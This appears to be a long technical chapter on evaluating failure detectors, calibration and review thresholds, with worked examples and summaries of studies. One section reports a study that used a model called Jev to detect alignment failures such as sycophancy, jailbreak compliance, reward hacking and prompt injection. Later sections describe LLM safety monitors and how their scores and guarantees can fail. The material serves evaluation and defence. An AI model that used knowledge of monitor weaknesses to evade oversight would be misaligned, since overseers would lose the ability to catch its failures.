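A pooled figure is appropriate when one team reviews a single queue of answers from all the groups. If the team has time to check 40 of the 200 answers, it finds 20 failures on average using the easy-or-hard detector and 12 choosing at random. Joham and colleagues make the same argument for triage across several hospitals and recommend reporting both figures.

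Evaluators should report results separately for each group when each hospital reviews only its own cases, or when the mix of cases may change. A detector that only separates easy cases from hard ones would be useless at a hospital that saw only hard cases. Separate results also show who is affected by the remaining errors. For example, a team that checked only the answers to hard questions would miss all 10 failures on the easy ones.

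If the groups are known, an evaluator can also use each group's failure rate as a baseline score for its outputs. A detector that only distinguishes easy groups from hard ones would score the same as this baseline.

### Jev and ten kinds of alignment failure

Jev is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of generated words. *Just Ask Jev* tests it as a detector of ten types of alignment failure, in which a language model behaves against its developers' or users' intentions. These include sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is graded). The test uses 44 existing benchmarks and 7,193 cases from five small open models.

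Jev's verdicts can be wrong, so its confidence can serve as a failure detector. For a yes-or-no question, the verdict is "yes" if the probability is at least 0.5, and the confidence is the probability's distance from 0.5. A verdict counts as a failure if it differs from the benchmark's label.

The researchers give pooled results for four combinations of question and answer format. Between 81% and 83% of all verdicts were right. Among the most confident 20%, between 1.7% and 3.5% were wrong (the top-20% risk). The AUROC of the confidence was between 0.745 and 0.780. Results differ greatly between types of failure, so the pooled figures may make Jev's most confident verdicts look safer to accept than they are for some types.

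| Type of alignment failure | AUROC of Jev's confidence |
|---|---:|
| Reward hacking | 0.878 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.846 |
| Deception | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.575 |
| Social bias | 0.355 |

On social bias, Jev's wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than its right ones, and every verdict in the most confident 10% was wrong. Only 199 of the benchmark's 7,193 cases test social bias, so this had little effect on the pooled accuracy. When the researchers gave every type of failure equal weight, accuracy on the most confident half of yes-or-no verdicts was 88.3%, compared with 93.1% when they pooled the verdicts.

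The likely cause is a mismatch between the question and the label, which records whether a model's outputs about people of different genders or races differ in a stereotyped way. About 90% of the social-bias cases had a positive label, but Jev's average probability was only 35%, so most of its confident errors were presumably answers of "no". Jev might do better with another question, but a user who relied on the pooled 97% wouldn't know there was a problem.

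Pooling also hid two strong, opposite relationships in a sycophancy benchmark, where a user suggests an answer before the model replies and the label records whether the reply is wrong. The researchers asked Jev whether the model had deferred to the user. When the user's suggestion was wrong, Jev's answer detected wrong replies with an AUROC of 0.746. When the suggestion was right, deferring led to a correct reply, and AUROC was 0.216. Pooled AUROC was 0.489, about what an uninformative score would give.

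A poor result in one group can also be a sign of bad labels. Jev's AUROC was 0.231 on a benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the data that a model processes. The benchmark counted an attack as successful only if the model solved the hidden task correctly. In 83 of the 89 cases labelled unsuccessful, the model had obeyed the hidden instruction but given a wrong answer. With corrected labels, Jev separated the cases almost perfectly, although only 7 of the 300 were then negative.

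Calibration errors can also cancel between groups. Jev's probabilities had an ECE of 0.047 when 31 benchmarks were pooled, but the median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168. Sampling error alone would have produced about 0.074. The probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the pooled ECE is a poor guide for a user with one task.

### Every population has a top 20%

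Every set of outputs has a most confident fifth, even if all the outputs are wrong. Suppose a hospital releases the 20 most confident of each day's 100 readings. If a scanner fault makes the model misread every scan one day, the hospital will still release 20 readings, all wrong. A percentile only compares an output's confidence with that of the others in its set, so a high percentile doesn't guarantee that the output is reliable.

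Less extreme changes cause the same problem. Suppose a company uses the easy-or-hard detector to accept the more confident half of a model's answers. When half the questions are easy, it accepts only answers to easy questions, and 10% of them are wrong. If only a fifth of the questions are easy, it has to accept some answers to hard questions too. Out of every 100 answers, it then accepts 20 to easy questions and 30 to hard ones, and about 17 of those 50, or 34%, are wrong.

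A fixed score cutoff would accept only the 20 easy answers and keep the failure rate at 10%, but the company would have to check 80 answers instead of 50. The workload under a fixed cutoff changes with the population, so a team with a limited budget may not be able to check every answer that needs checking.

The fixed cutoff's failure rate also stays the same only if 10% of the easy answers are still wrong. If a change in the input made 40% of them wrong without changing their scores, the company would accept the same 20 answers, with 8 errors instead of 2, and would need new labels to notice the increase.

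A detector can rank cases well and still classify them poorly at a given cutoff. On one benchmark of attempts to hijack a model, Jev ranked successful attacks above unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of 0.953. But it gave so few of the successful attacks a probability above 0.5 that its F1 at that cutoff was 0.095.

### A benchmark of changed images

Until the early 2020s, researchers rarely tested failure detectors under a wide range of realistic changes in the data. Jaeger and colleagues observed in 2022 that most tests of misclassification detectors used images much like the training data. Researchers working on out-of-distribution detection used changed data, but the changed images almost always showed classes the model had never seen.

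Their benchmark covered three kinds of change. Some images belonged to a familiar class but an unfamiliar variety. Others had one of 15 types of corruption, at one of five strengths. The rest showed new classes, either related to the training classes or from a different setting. When testing on new classes, they excluded familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the result would measure only how well a score detected images from new classes.

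They also tested methods that separate research communities had rarely compared, including entropy, repeated predictions and networks trained to estimate their own confidence. None of these beat the maximum softmax probability overall on AURC, their main measure.

This result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns image classifiers from 2022 or earlier. Traub and colleagues later showed that rankings of confidence scores can change when AUGRC replaces AURC, and the best detector overall can still do badly under a particular change. But the result was a good reason to compare any new detector with a simple baseline on changed data, and later studies have often found the baseline hard to beat.

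### Chest X-rays at outside hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested failure detection after a real change of hospital. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, and tested both on new X-rays from the same centre, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network scored up to 12 findings per X-ray and classified a finding as present if its score passed a threshold chosen on NIH data.

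Outside NIH, the networks mostly kept their ability to rank patients by how likely they were to have a finding. On the eight findings that Stanford's labels cover, the convolutional network's average diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On the ten findings with enough cases in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The thresholds transferred much worse. The convolutional network found 42% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, although its AUROC for edema there was 0.83.

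The counts that Chapagai and colleagues give also show how the share of flagged findings changed under fixed thresholds.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Findings actually present | 5.9% | 14.7% | 4.1% |
| Flagged by the convolutional network | 7.6% | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Flagged by the transformer | 7.7% | 11.8% | 4.2% |

Findings were about two and a half times as common in the Stanford data as in the NIH data, but the convolutional network flagged only slightly more of them. The comparison is approximate because Stanford's labels cover fewer findings. Even so, a hospital that used the NIH figures to decide how many reviewers it needs could badly misjudge the workload.

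Chapagai and colleagues used each score's distance from its threshold as a measure of confidence to detect failures among the flagged findings. Between 47% and 66% of flags were false, depending on the network and site. The AUROC for separating true flags from false ones was between 0.61 and 0.69 in every case. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, the share fell from 57% to 42%. The detector therefore still worked after the move, but many of the flags in the more confident half were false.

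Chapagai and colleagues also tested saliency maps, heatmaps of the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. They scored how concentrated each heatmap was on the chest by dividing the share of the heatmap inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. Doctors might expect a flag to be more reliable when this score is higher. For the convolutional network, the score had an AUROC of 0.484 at NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi.

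The higher AUROC in Hanoi mostly came from pooling the findings. The median AUROC for individual findings was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so the heatmap score had little ability to separate true from false flags for the same finding. The pooled AUROC was apparently higher in Hanoi because the network flagged a different mix of findings there, and its flags for some findings were wrong more often than for others.

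The difference between hospitals also harmed a detector that combined several signals. Chapagai and colleagues fitted one on NIH data, in which more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for the other signals. The detector therefore assigned lower confidence when a heatmap was concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, and including the heatmap score reduced AUROC by 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.032). Refitting the detector on Hanoi data corrected the direction, but the heatmap score still added no clear benefit.

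Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while groups of radiologists labelled the outside X-rays. Errors in the NIH labels could have lowered the AUROCs on the NIH X-rays, so a higher AUROC in Hanoi doesn't prove that a score worked better there.

### Moving a probe between mathematics datasets

A detector that learns from failure labels can also go wrong by learning patterns that hold only for its training task. Gulati and Wunder tested this with the probes that had found more errors than the model's own judgment at a 5% review budget. They trained each probe on school problems (GSM8K) and tested it on competition problems (MATH), then did the reverse.

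| Model and test problems | AUROC, judge | AUROC, probe trained on the same dataset | AUROC, probe trained on the other dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Gemma, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

The transferred probe did worse in all six cases, by 0.040 to 0.270, and the judge's score beat it in five. For Llama on MATH, the probe went from 0.169 above the judge to 0.100 below it. Testing the probe only on GSM8K would have given a developer no reason to expect this.

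Gulati and Wunder also corrected some probes for seven surface features, such as solution length. These probes transferred from GSM8K to MATH even less well than the ordinary ones. Their AUROC fell by 0.249 to 0.405, compared with 0.106 to 0.270 for the ordinary probes. This may be because the surface features and the activations are related differently in the two datasets, so a correction fitted on one adds errors on the other.

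A detector that used only the seven surface features lost at most 0.030 in any transfer. But it was clearly better than the judge in only one of the six cases, so stability alone didn't make it a good choice.

The experiment can't show that the change of problems caused the losses, because on MATH the models also ran with less precise weights and could write longer solutions. Whichever change was responsible, the advice for developers is the same. Gulati and Wunder recommend retesting a probe on labelled outputs from the intended model, task and settings, and using the judge's score if no such labels are available.

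### A screening test for twenty language models

Language models also differ in whether their stated confidence is informative at all. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested a screen for identifying models whose confidence is uninformative. Twenty models each answered 524 questions across six kinds of task. For each answer, a model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, and these two choices gave a confidence score from 0 to 3. The screen rated each model's confidence as valid, indeterminate or invalid, based on warning signs such as the model keeping nearly every answer or most of its withdrawn answers being correct.

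Mean AUROC was 0.624 for the 14 models rated valid, 0.554 for the 3 rated indeterminate and 0.357 for the 3 rated invalid. The last average is misleading because DeepSeek-R1, with an AUROC of 0.031, pulls it down. The other two invalid models had AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.518. They kept nearly every answer, so their scores barely separated correct answers from wrong ones.

DeepSeek-R1's confidence scores were highly informative but reversed, with wrong answers tending to score higher than correct ones. Only 25% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with 99% of those it withdrew. Accuracy was 85% over all its answers but 11% among the most confident 10%, so a developer who selected those answers would have selected mostly errors. The model may have mixed up "keep" and "withdraw".

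The screen is less useful for separating weak signals from moderate ones. It rated Gemini 3 Flash valid and Gemma 3 12B only indeterminate, although Gemma had the higher AUROC (0.615, against 0.539 for Gemini). The evidence is also partly circular, since the screen and AUROC both measure whether confidence goes with correctness, and Cacioli computed them from the same answers. As a check, Cacioli applied the screen to a random half of the questions and measured AUROC on the other half. Over 1,000 such splits, the gap between valid and invalid models shrank but never reversed. This shows that the ratings carry over to similar questions, but not necessarily to a different benchmark.

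A good overall AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful ranking on every kind of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall AUROC, at 0.717, but scored 0.965 on tasks of executive function and 0.485 on tasks of prospective regulation. Cacioli writes that every valid model fell below 0.55 on at least one kind of task, but the paper's table gives 0.558 as Qwen Coder 480B's lowest value. Some of the variation is sampling error, because each kind of task had only 60 to 116 questions and few wrong answers. A developer who plans to use a model for one kind of task should still measure its confidence on that task.

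## Turning a ranking into probabilities and thresholds

A team that can check exactly 20 outputs a day needs only a ranking, because it checks the 20 with the lowest confidence scores. A team that can choose how much to review also needs to know how likely an output is to be wrong, so it can weigh that against the cost of a review. If a product shows patients the probability that a reading is wrong, that probability also has to match the failure rate.

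Probabilities also make detectors easier to combine. Suppose the base failure rate is 30%, and one detector gives an output a 25% chance of failure while another gives it 40%. If the detectors' scores are independent among failures and among correct outputs, the combined odds are the product of the two odds divided by the base odds, or (1/3 × 2/3) ÷ (3/7) = 0.52, which is a 34% chance of failure. Raw scores such as a distance and an entropy can't be combined this way until someone has used labels to turn each into a probability.

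### Choosing how much to review

Suppose a missed failure costs as much as five reviews, and review catches every failure. Leaving an output with failure chance p unchecked costs 5p reviews on average, and checking it costs one, so the team should check every output with a failure chance above 20%. The rule from Subramani and colleagues, H ÷ (B + H), gives the same answer. Accepting a correct output saves one review (B = 1), and checking a wrong one saves four on balance (H = 4), so the team should accept an output only if its chance of being correct is above 4 ÷ (1 + 4), or 80%.

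For detector A, the last three groups have failure rates of 25%, 40% and 65%, so the team should check all 60 of those outputs.

| Outputs checked | Reviews | Missed failures | Total cost in reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| 81–100 | 20 | 17 | 105 |
| 61–100 | 40 | 9 | 85 |
| 41–100 | 60 | 4 | 80 |
| 21–100 | 80 | 1 | 85 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With detector A, checking only the bottom 20% costs 105, which is more than checking everything. With detector B, 20 reviews cost 85 because B puts 17 failures in its last group, but no other number of reviews would bring B's cost below 85. B is therefore better for a team limited to 20 reviews, while a team that can choose how many reviews to do should use A.

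The 20% cutoff assumes that reviewers catch every failure they look at. If they caught only 80%, a review would save 4p instead of 5p, and the cutoff would rise to 25%.

### Platt scaling

Detector A has only five score levels, so counting failures at each level is enough. A detector with a different score for almost every output needs a formula that turns scores into probabilities. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

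chance of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Here s is a score that rises with risk, such as a distance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect labelled outputs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Find the a and b that make those labels most probable.
3. Put the score of each new output into the formula.
4. Test the resulting probabilities on a third set of labelled outputs, with ECE or the Brier score.

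The first step needs new labels because a trained detector usually separates its own training examples better than fresh ones. A curve fitted to the training examples would give probabilities that are too extreme. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided 48 articles into three groups of 16, one to train a probe, one to fit the curve and one for internal checks. They rotated the groups through all six arrangements, averaged the six probabilities, and ran the main test on 164 other articles.

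The fit depends on the scale of the score. The table shows Platt scaling fitted to detector A's distances (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) and to their logarithms.

| Position in the ranking | Failure rate | Fitted to distances | Fitted to logarithms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–20 | 5% | 12.6% | 6.0% |
| 21–40 | 15% | 14.7% | 12.7% |
| 41–60 | 25% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| 61–80 | 40% | 34.0% | 43.1% |
| 81–100 | 65% | 68.9% | 63.3% |

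The curve fits the logarithms well and the distances poorly. With the distances, the middle group's estimated failure probability is 19.9%, just under the 20% cutoff, so the team would leave those 20 outputs unchecked and pay 85 instead of 80, even though both versions have the same ranking.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of failure never falls as confidence falls, not that it follows a particular curve. The method first sorts labelled outputs by confidence. Wherever a more confident group has a higher failure rate than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both the average rate. It repeats this until no reversals remain. A new output gets the failure rate of the group its score falls into.

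Detector A's failure rates already rise from group to group, so isotonic regression returns them unchanged. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it gives the same answer for distances and their logarithms. Detector C has failure rates of 5%, 40%, 25%, 15% and 65%. The method first merges the 40% and 25% groups into one with 32.5%, then merges that with the 15% group. It therefore assigns all 60 outputs in the middle three groups a 26.7% chance of failure.

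Isotonic regression's flexibility is risky when there are few labels. If every output has its own score and the most confident failure ranks 15th, isotonic regression gives the first 14 outputs a 0% chance of failure. But zero failures in 14 outputs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%. Platt scaling never gives a probability of exactly 0%, and its estimates vary less on small samples because it fits only two numbers. However, they can be wrong at every score if the true relationship isn't S-shaped.

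### What recalibration does to the ranking

Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged as long as a is positive, because the curve then always rises. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but it can tie outputs that had different scores. For detector C, the ties raise AUROC from 0.681 to 0.729 because the middle groups were in the wrong order, though new outputs might not show the same gain. But because of the ties, a team that wants to check C's bottom 40 outputs can no longer tell which 20 of the middle 60 to include.

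Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask how much calibration can help a system that accepts its most confident outputs. They measure the gap between the system's accuracy at a given coverage and the accuracy that a perfect ordering would reach. For detector A at 80% coverage, the gap is 8.75 percentage points. They argue that isotonic regression doesn't change this gap because the system still accepts the same outputs, but this is true only when the threshold doesn't fall inside a group of tied scores.

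They also tested temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a classifier. It divides all of the model's raw class scores by one number, T, before the softmax. Unlike Platt scaling of a single score, this can change which of two outputs has the higher maximum probability. Suppose the top class's raw score is 1 above that of its only serious rival in one output, and 2 above those of each of two rivals in another. The maximum probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79 when T is 1, but 0.62 and 0.58 when T is 2.

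In practice, on three networks that sorted photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling clearly lowered ECE but left excess AURC, the paper's summary of the gap, largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most. Part of that reduction may come from the averaged model making fewer mistakes, since excess AURC depends on the error rate. The temperature scaling result doesn't have this problem because the predictions stay the same. A better ranking needs information that the original score lacks, such as disagreement between networks or the model's activations.

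Calibrating a model during training can make the ranking worse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained image classifiers with several popular methods for reducing overconfidence. Label smoothing trains the network towards a target slightly below 100% for the correct class. Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to images the network already classifies well. The table shows results for one network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

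| Training method | AUROC | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.0099 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.0151 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 |

Calibration did improve, with mixup lowering ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% and focal loss lowering it to 1.6%. But label smoothing and mixup improved it partly by making the network less confident when it was right, so correct and wrong predictions overlapped more. Each method trains a new network, so the AUROCs come from different sets of errors, but that doesn't seem to explain the result because the AURC figures imply error rates of about 6% to 7% for all four networks. The harm was smaller on CIFAR-100, where mixup even improved AURC for three of the four architectures, although two of those gains were within the ordinary variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues' finding is a good reason to measure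 AUROC again after any change in training, although it doesn't show that every change will do harm.

A bad ranking can also be mistaken for a calibration problem. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked language models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 405B's predictions were right 80.0% of the time overall but only 76.3% of the time at the highest confidence, so its confidence ranked them badly. No rescaling that keeps the order could fix this, because relabelling the top level "76%" would not make it more accurate than the rest. Gondil instead blames the model's poor calibration (an ECE of 0.216) and concludes that routing by confidence requires good calibration.

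### Separating miscalibration from poor ranking

The Brier score mixes the two problems, but an evaluator can separate them by recalibrating the probabilities with isotonic regression on the test labels and seeing how much the score improves. Zhang and colleagues use this version of the split:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate. Miscalibration is how much the isotonic fit lowers the detector's score, and discrimination is how far the recalibrated score falls below the constant forecast's score. For detector A, uncertainty is 0.210 and discrimination is 0.044 on any scale that keeps the order. Miscalibration is 0.064 with the logarithmic rescaling, 0.028 with the linear one, and below 0.001 after Platt scaling of the logarithms. Recalibration can therefore lower A's Brier score from 0.230 with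 the logarithmic rescaling to 0.166, but no further.

The isotonic fit is scored on the same answers used to fit it, so it makes the detector look slightly better than it is. The fitted probabilities help explain a score, but a developer should not use them in a product.

Zhang and colleagues used the split to test whether calibration could make up for poor training data. Their probes use a language model's activations to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. A system can use this prediction to decide when to abstain. They trained one set of probes on unanswerable questions with their original passages, which were often on the right topic, and another set on the same questions with the passage left blank. They then calibrated both sets on the same labelled examples, with passages included, and tested them on 1,312 new questions from SQuAD 2.0, half of them answerable.

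| Model and training | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, original passages | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.167 | 0.947 |
| Qwen, blank passages | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.152 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, original passages | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.934 |
| Gemma, blank passages | 0.121 | 0.007 | 0.136 | 0.904 |

All four probes are well calibrated. Nearly all of the difference in Brier score between the two kinds of training comes from discrimination, so more calibration would not have closed it. A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the probes trained on blank passages had AUROCs of at least 0.998 in development, where the unanswerable test questions also had blank passages.

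Training on original passages wasn't always better. With a simpler kind of probe on Gemma, combined with a score from the model's output, training on blank passages gave a slightly better Brier score. The study provides stronger evidence about what calibration can fix than about which training data to use.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case where probes ranked examples well but used a poor threshold. The probes had to tell passages with useful evidence from passages with an irrelevant extra sentence. Within each scenario, AUROC was 1.000 for both models. But with the threshold chosen on the training examples, accuracy averaged over the two classes was only 0.638 for Qwen and 0.589 for Gemma. Choosing the threshold on other labelled scenarios of the right kind raised these to 0.898 and 0.920, without changing the probes.

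### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A developer can also set a threshold that limits one kind of error without estimating probabilities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores a language model's output after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. The monitor can err by flagging a safe output (a false alarm) or by never flagging an unsafe one (a missed failure).

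To limit missed failures, the developer needs a set of labelled failures. If k of f failures would escape at some threshold, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) ÷ (f + 1) ≤ the target rate

and the developer picks the acceptable threshold that flags the fewest outputs. The added 1 allows for the next failure, as if it too were going to escape. Suppose the target for detector A is 20%. Flagging 40 outputs lets 9 of the 30 failures escape, and 10 ÷ 31 is 32%, which is too high. Flagging 60 lets 4 escape, and 5 ÷ 31 is 16%, so the developer flags the bottom 60.

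The calculation uses only counts, so the scores can be in any units. It assumes that the labelled failures and the next failure are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next failure is then equally likely to take any of the 31 places in a ranking by score. Independent samples from one unchanging source meet this condition. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the condition no longer holds and the guarantee fails, as the evidence on changed conditions would suggest. Labels from an unreliable grader also weaken the guarantee, because it then limits only the errors that the grader recognises.

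The guarantee holds on average over the labelled sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses more than 20% of failures. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which requires an upper confidence limit on the miss rate to be below the target. Missing 4 of 30 failures gives an exact 95% upper limit of 28%. To get the limit below 20%, the developer would have to flag 80 of detector A's outputs, which would miss one failure and give a limit of 15%.

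When a developer limits one type of error, the rate of the other depends on the quality of the ranking. A's developer flags 60 outputs, including 34 of the 70 correct ones, so the false alarm rate is 49%. The same method can limit false alarms if it uses labelled correct outputs in place of failures. The bottom 20 outputs include 7 correct ones, and adding one to both counts gives 8 ÷ 71, or 11%, so a 10% limit on false alarms would prevent the developer from flagging even that group.

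Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on solutions to competition mathematics problems by Mistral 7B, which solved 26% of the problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%. A separate model, trained to judge each step, provided the score. False alarms stayed within the guaranteed limits, and the monitor caught wrong solutions after about half of the steps, earlier than a more complicated method that models how the scores change over time.

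They then replaced the judging model's score with the lowest token log-probability in each step, which Mistral already computes. This score is negative and isn't meant to be a probability of being correct, but the threshold method works on it unchanged. With a false alarm target of about 30%, the monitor caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% using the judging model. A guarantee on false alarms therefore doesn't show that a monitor is useful, so developers should also report the share of failures it catches.

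A strict limit on errors can also lower the overall score by rejecting too many correct answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the system kept Gemma's answer to a question only if a combined score was above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system would keep answers to at most 5% of the unanswerable questions in a calibration set. On the test questions, the system rejected 3,078 exactly correct answers. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers and gives credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions, was 60.2, compared with 70.7 for Gemma with no threshold.

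### Judging scores by expected cost or utility

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, think evaluators should measure the loss from decisions directly. They consider it a major flaw that AURC doesn't penalise uncertainties for being too high or too low as long as their order is right. In their simplest case, as in Chow's rule, accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and rejecting an answer has a loss of γ. If a missed failure is as bad as five reviews, γ is 0.2. Because γ varies between users, they average the loss over all values of γ, with a parameter n that controls how much weight each value gets.

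With n = 1, every γ has equal weight. If the stated chance of failure u can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the formula from Estienne and colleagues gives a penalty of u² for a correct answer and 1 + (1 − u)² for a wrong one. The average penalty is the Brier score plus the base failure rate. Detectors that score the same outputs share a base failure rate, so this average ranks them exactly as the Brier score does. With n = 0, low values of γ count for more, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as u approaches 0. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

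Subramani and colleagues propose a measure called EURO for a user whose costs are known. With t for the cutoff on the chance of being correct, it is

EURO = [(1 − t) × correct outputs accepted + t × failures withheld] ÷ [(1 − t) × all correct outputs + t × all failures]

A perfect detector scores 1. Under detector A's best policy at t = 0.8, the system accepts 36 correct outputs and withholds 26 failures, so EURO is 28 ÷ 38, or 0.74. The next table compares a forecast of 30% for every output with two ways of turning A's distances into probabilities.

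| Stated chance of failure | AUROC | Estienne's cost, n = 1 (lower is better) | EURO at t = 0.8 (higher is better) | Cost in reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, rescaled logarithms | 0.776 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 85 |
| A, Platt scaling of logarithms | 0.776 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 80 |
| 30% for every output | 0.500 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 100 |

Both cost-based measures show that Platt scaling improved the probabilities, which AUROC can't show. But they give opposite results for the rescaled logarithms, which are worse than a constant forecast on average over all values of γ but clearly better at the cutoff this team would use. A team that knows its costs should measure at those costs. Averaging over unknown costs requires choosing weights, and the default weights in both proposals are as open to dispute as those in Hand's H measure.

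Comparing estimators by measured utility can also reverse a ranking based on calibration alone. Subramani and colleagues compared ways of estimating whether a language model had called a software tool correctly, and averaged the results over six models. Two baseline estimators had a calibration error of 0.02, while a probe of the middle layers' activations had an error of 0.06. But EURO averaged over all cutoffs was 0.87 for the probe and 0.78 for the baselines. For a model that is right half the time, a constant forecast of 50% already gets 0.75, so a value near 0.8 can be only slightly better than a constant forecast.

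Expected cost is a good measure when users will act on the stated probability. Ranking metrics are still worth using for raw scores, because a score with a high expected cost may only need to be calibrated by fitting a two-parameter curve to a few hundred labels. Evaluators who compare detectors by cost should first calibrate them all on the same held-out labels. When the review budget is fixed, error recall at that budget is still the better measure.

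Cost-based tests should also include the option of using no detector. At t = 0.8, checking only detector A's bottom 20% has a EURO of 0.61, below the 0.63 for checking everything. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with real answers. They used the Qwen probe trained on blank passages to decide which answers to keep, with a threshold tuned on 128 examples. This gave an F1 of 78.7, compared with 81.5 for Qwen without the probe, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.923 on other questions from the same dataset.
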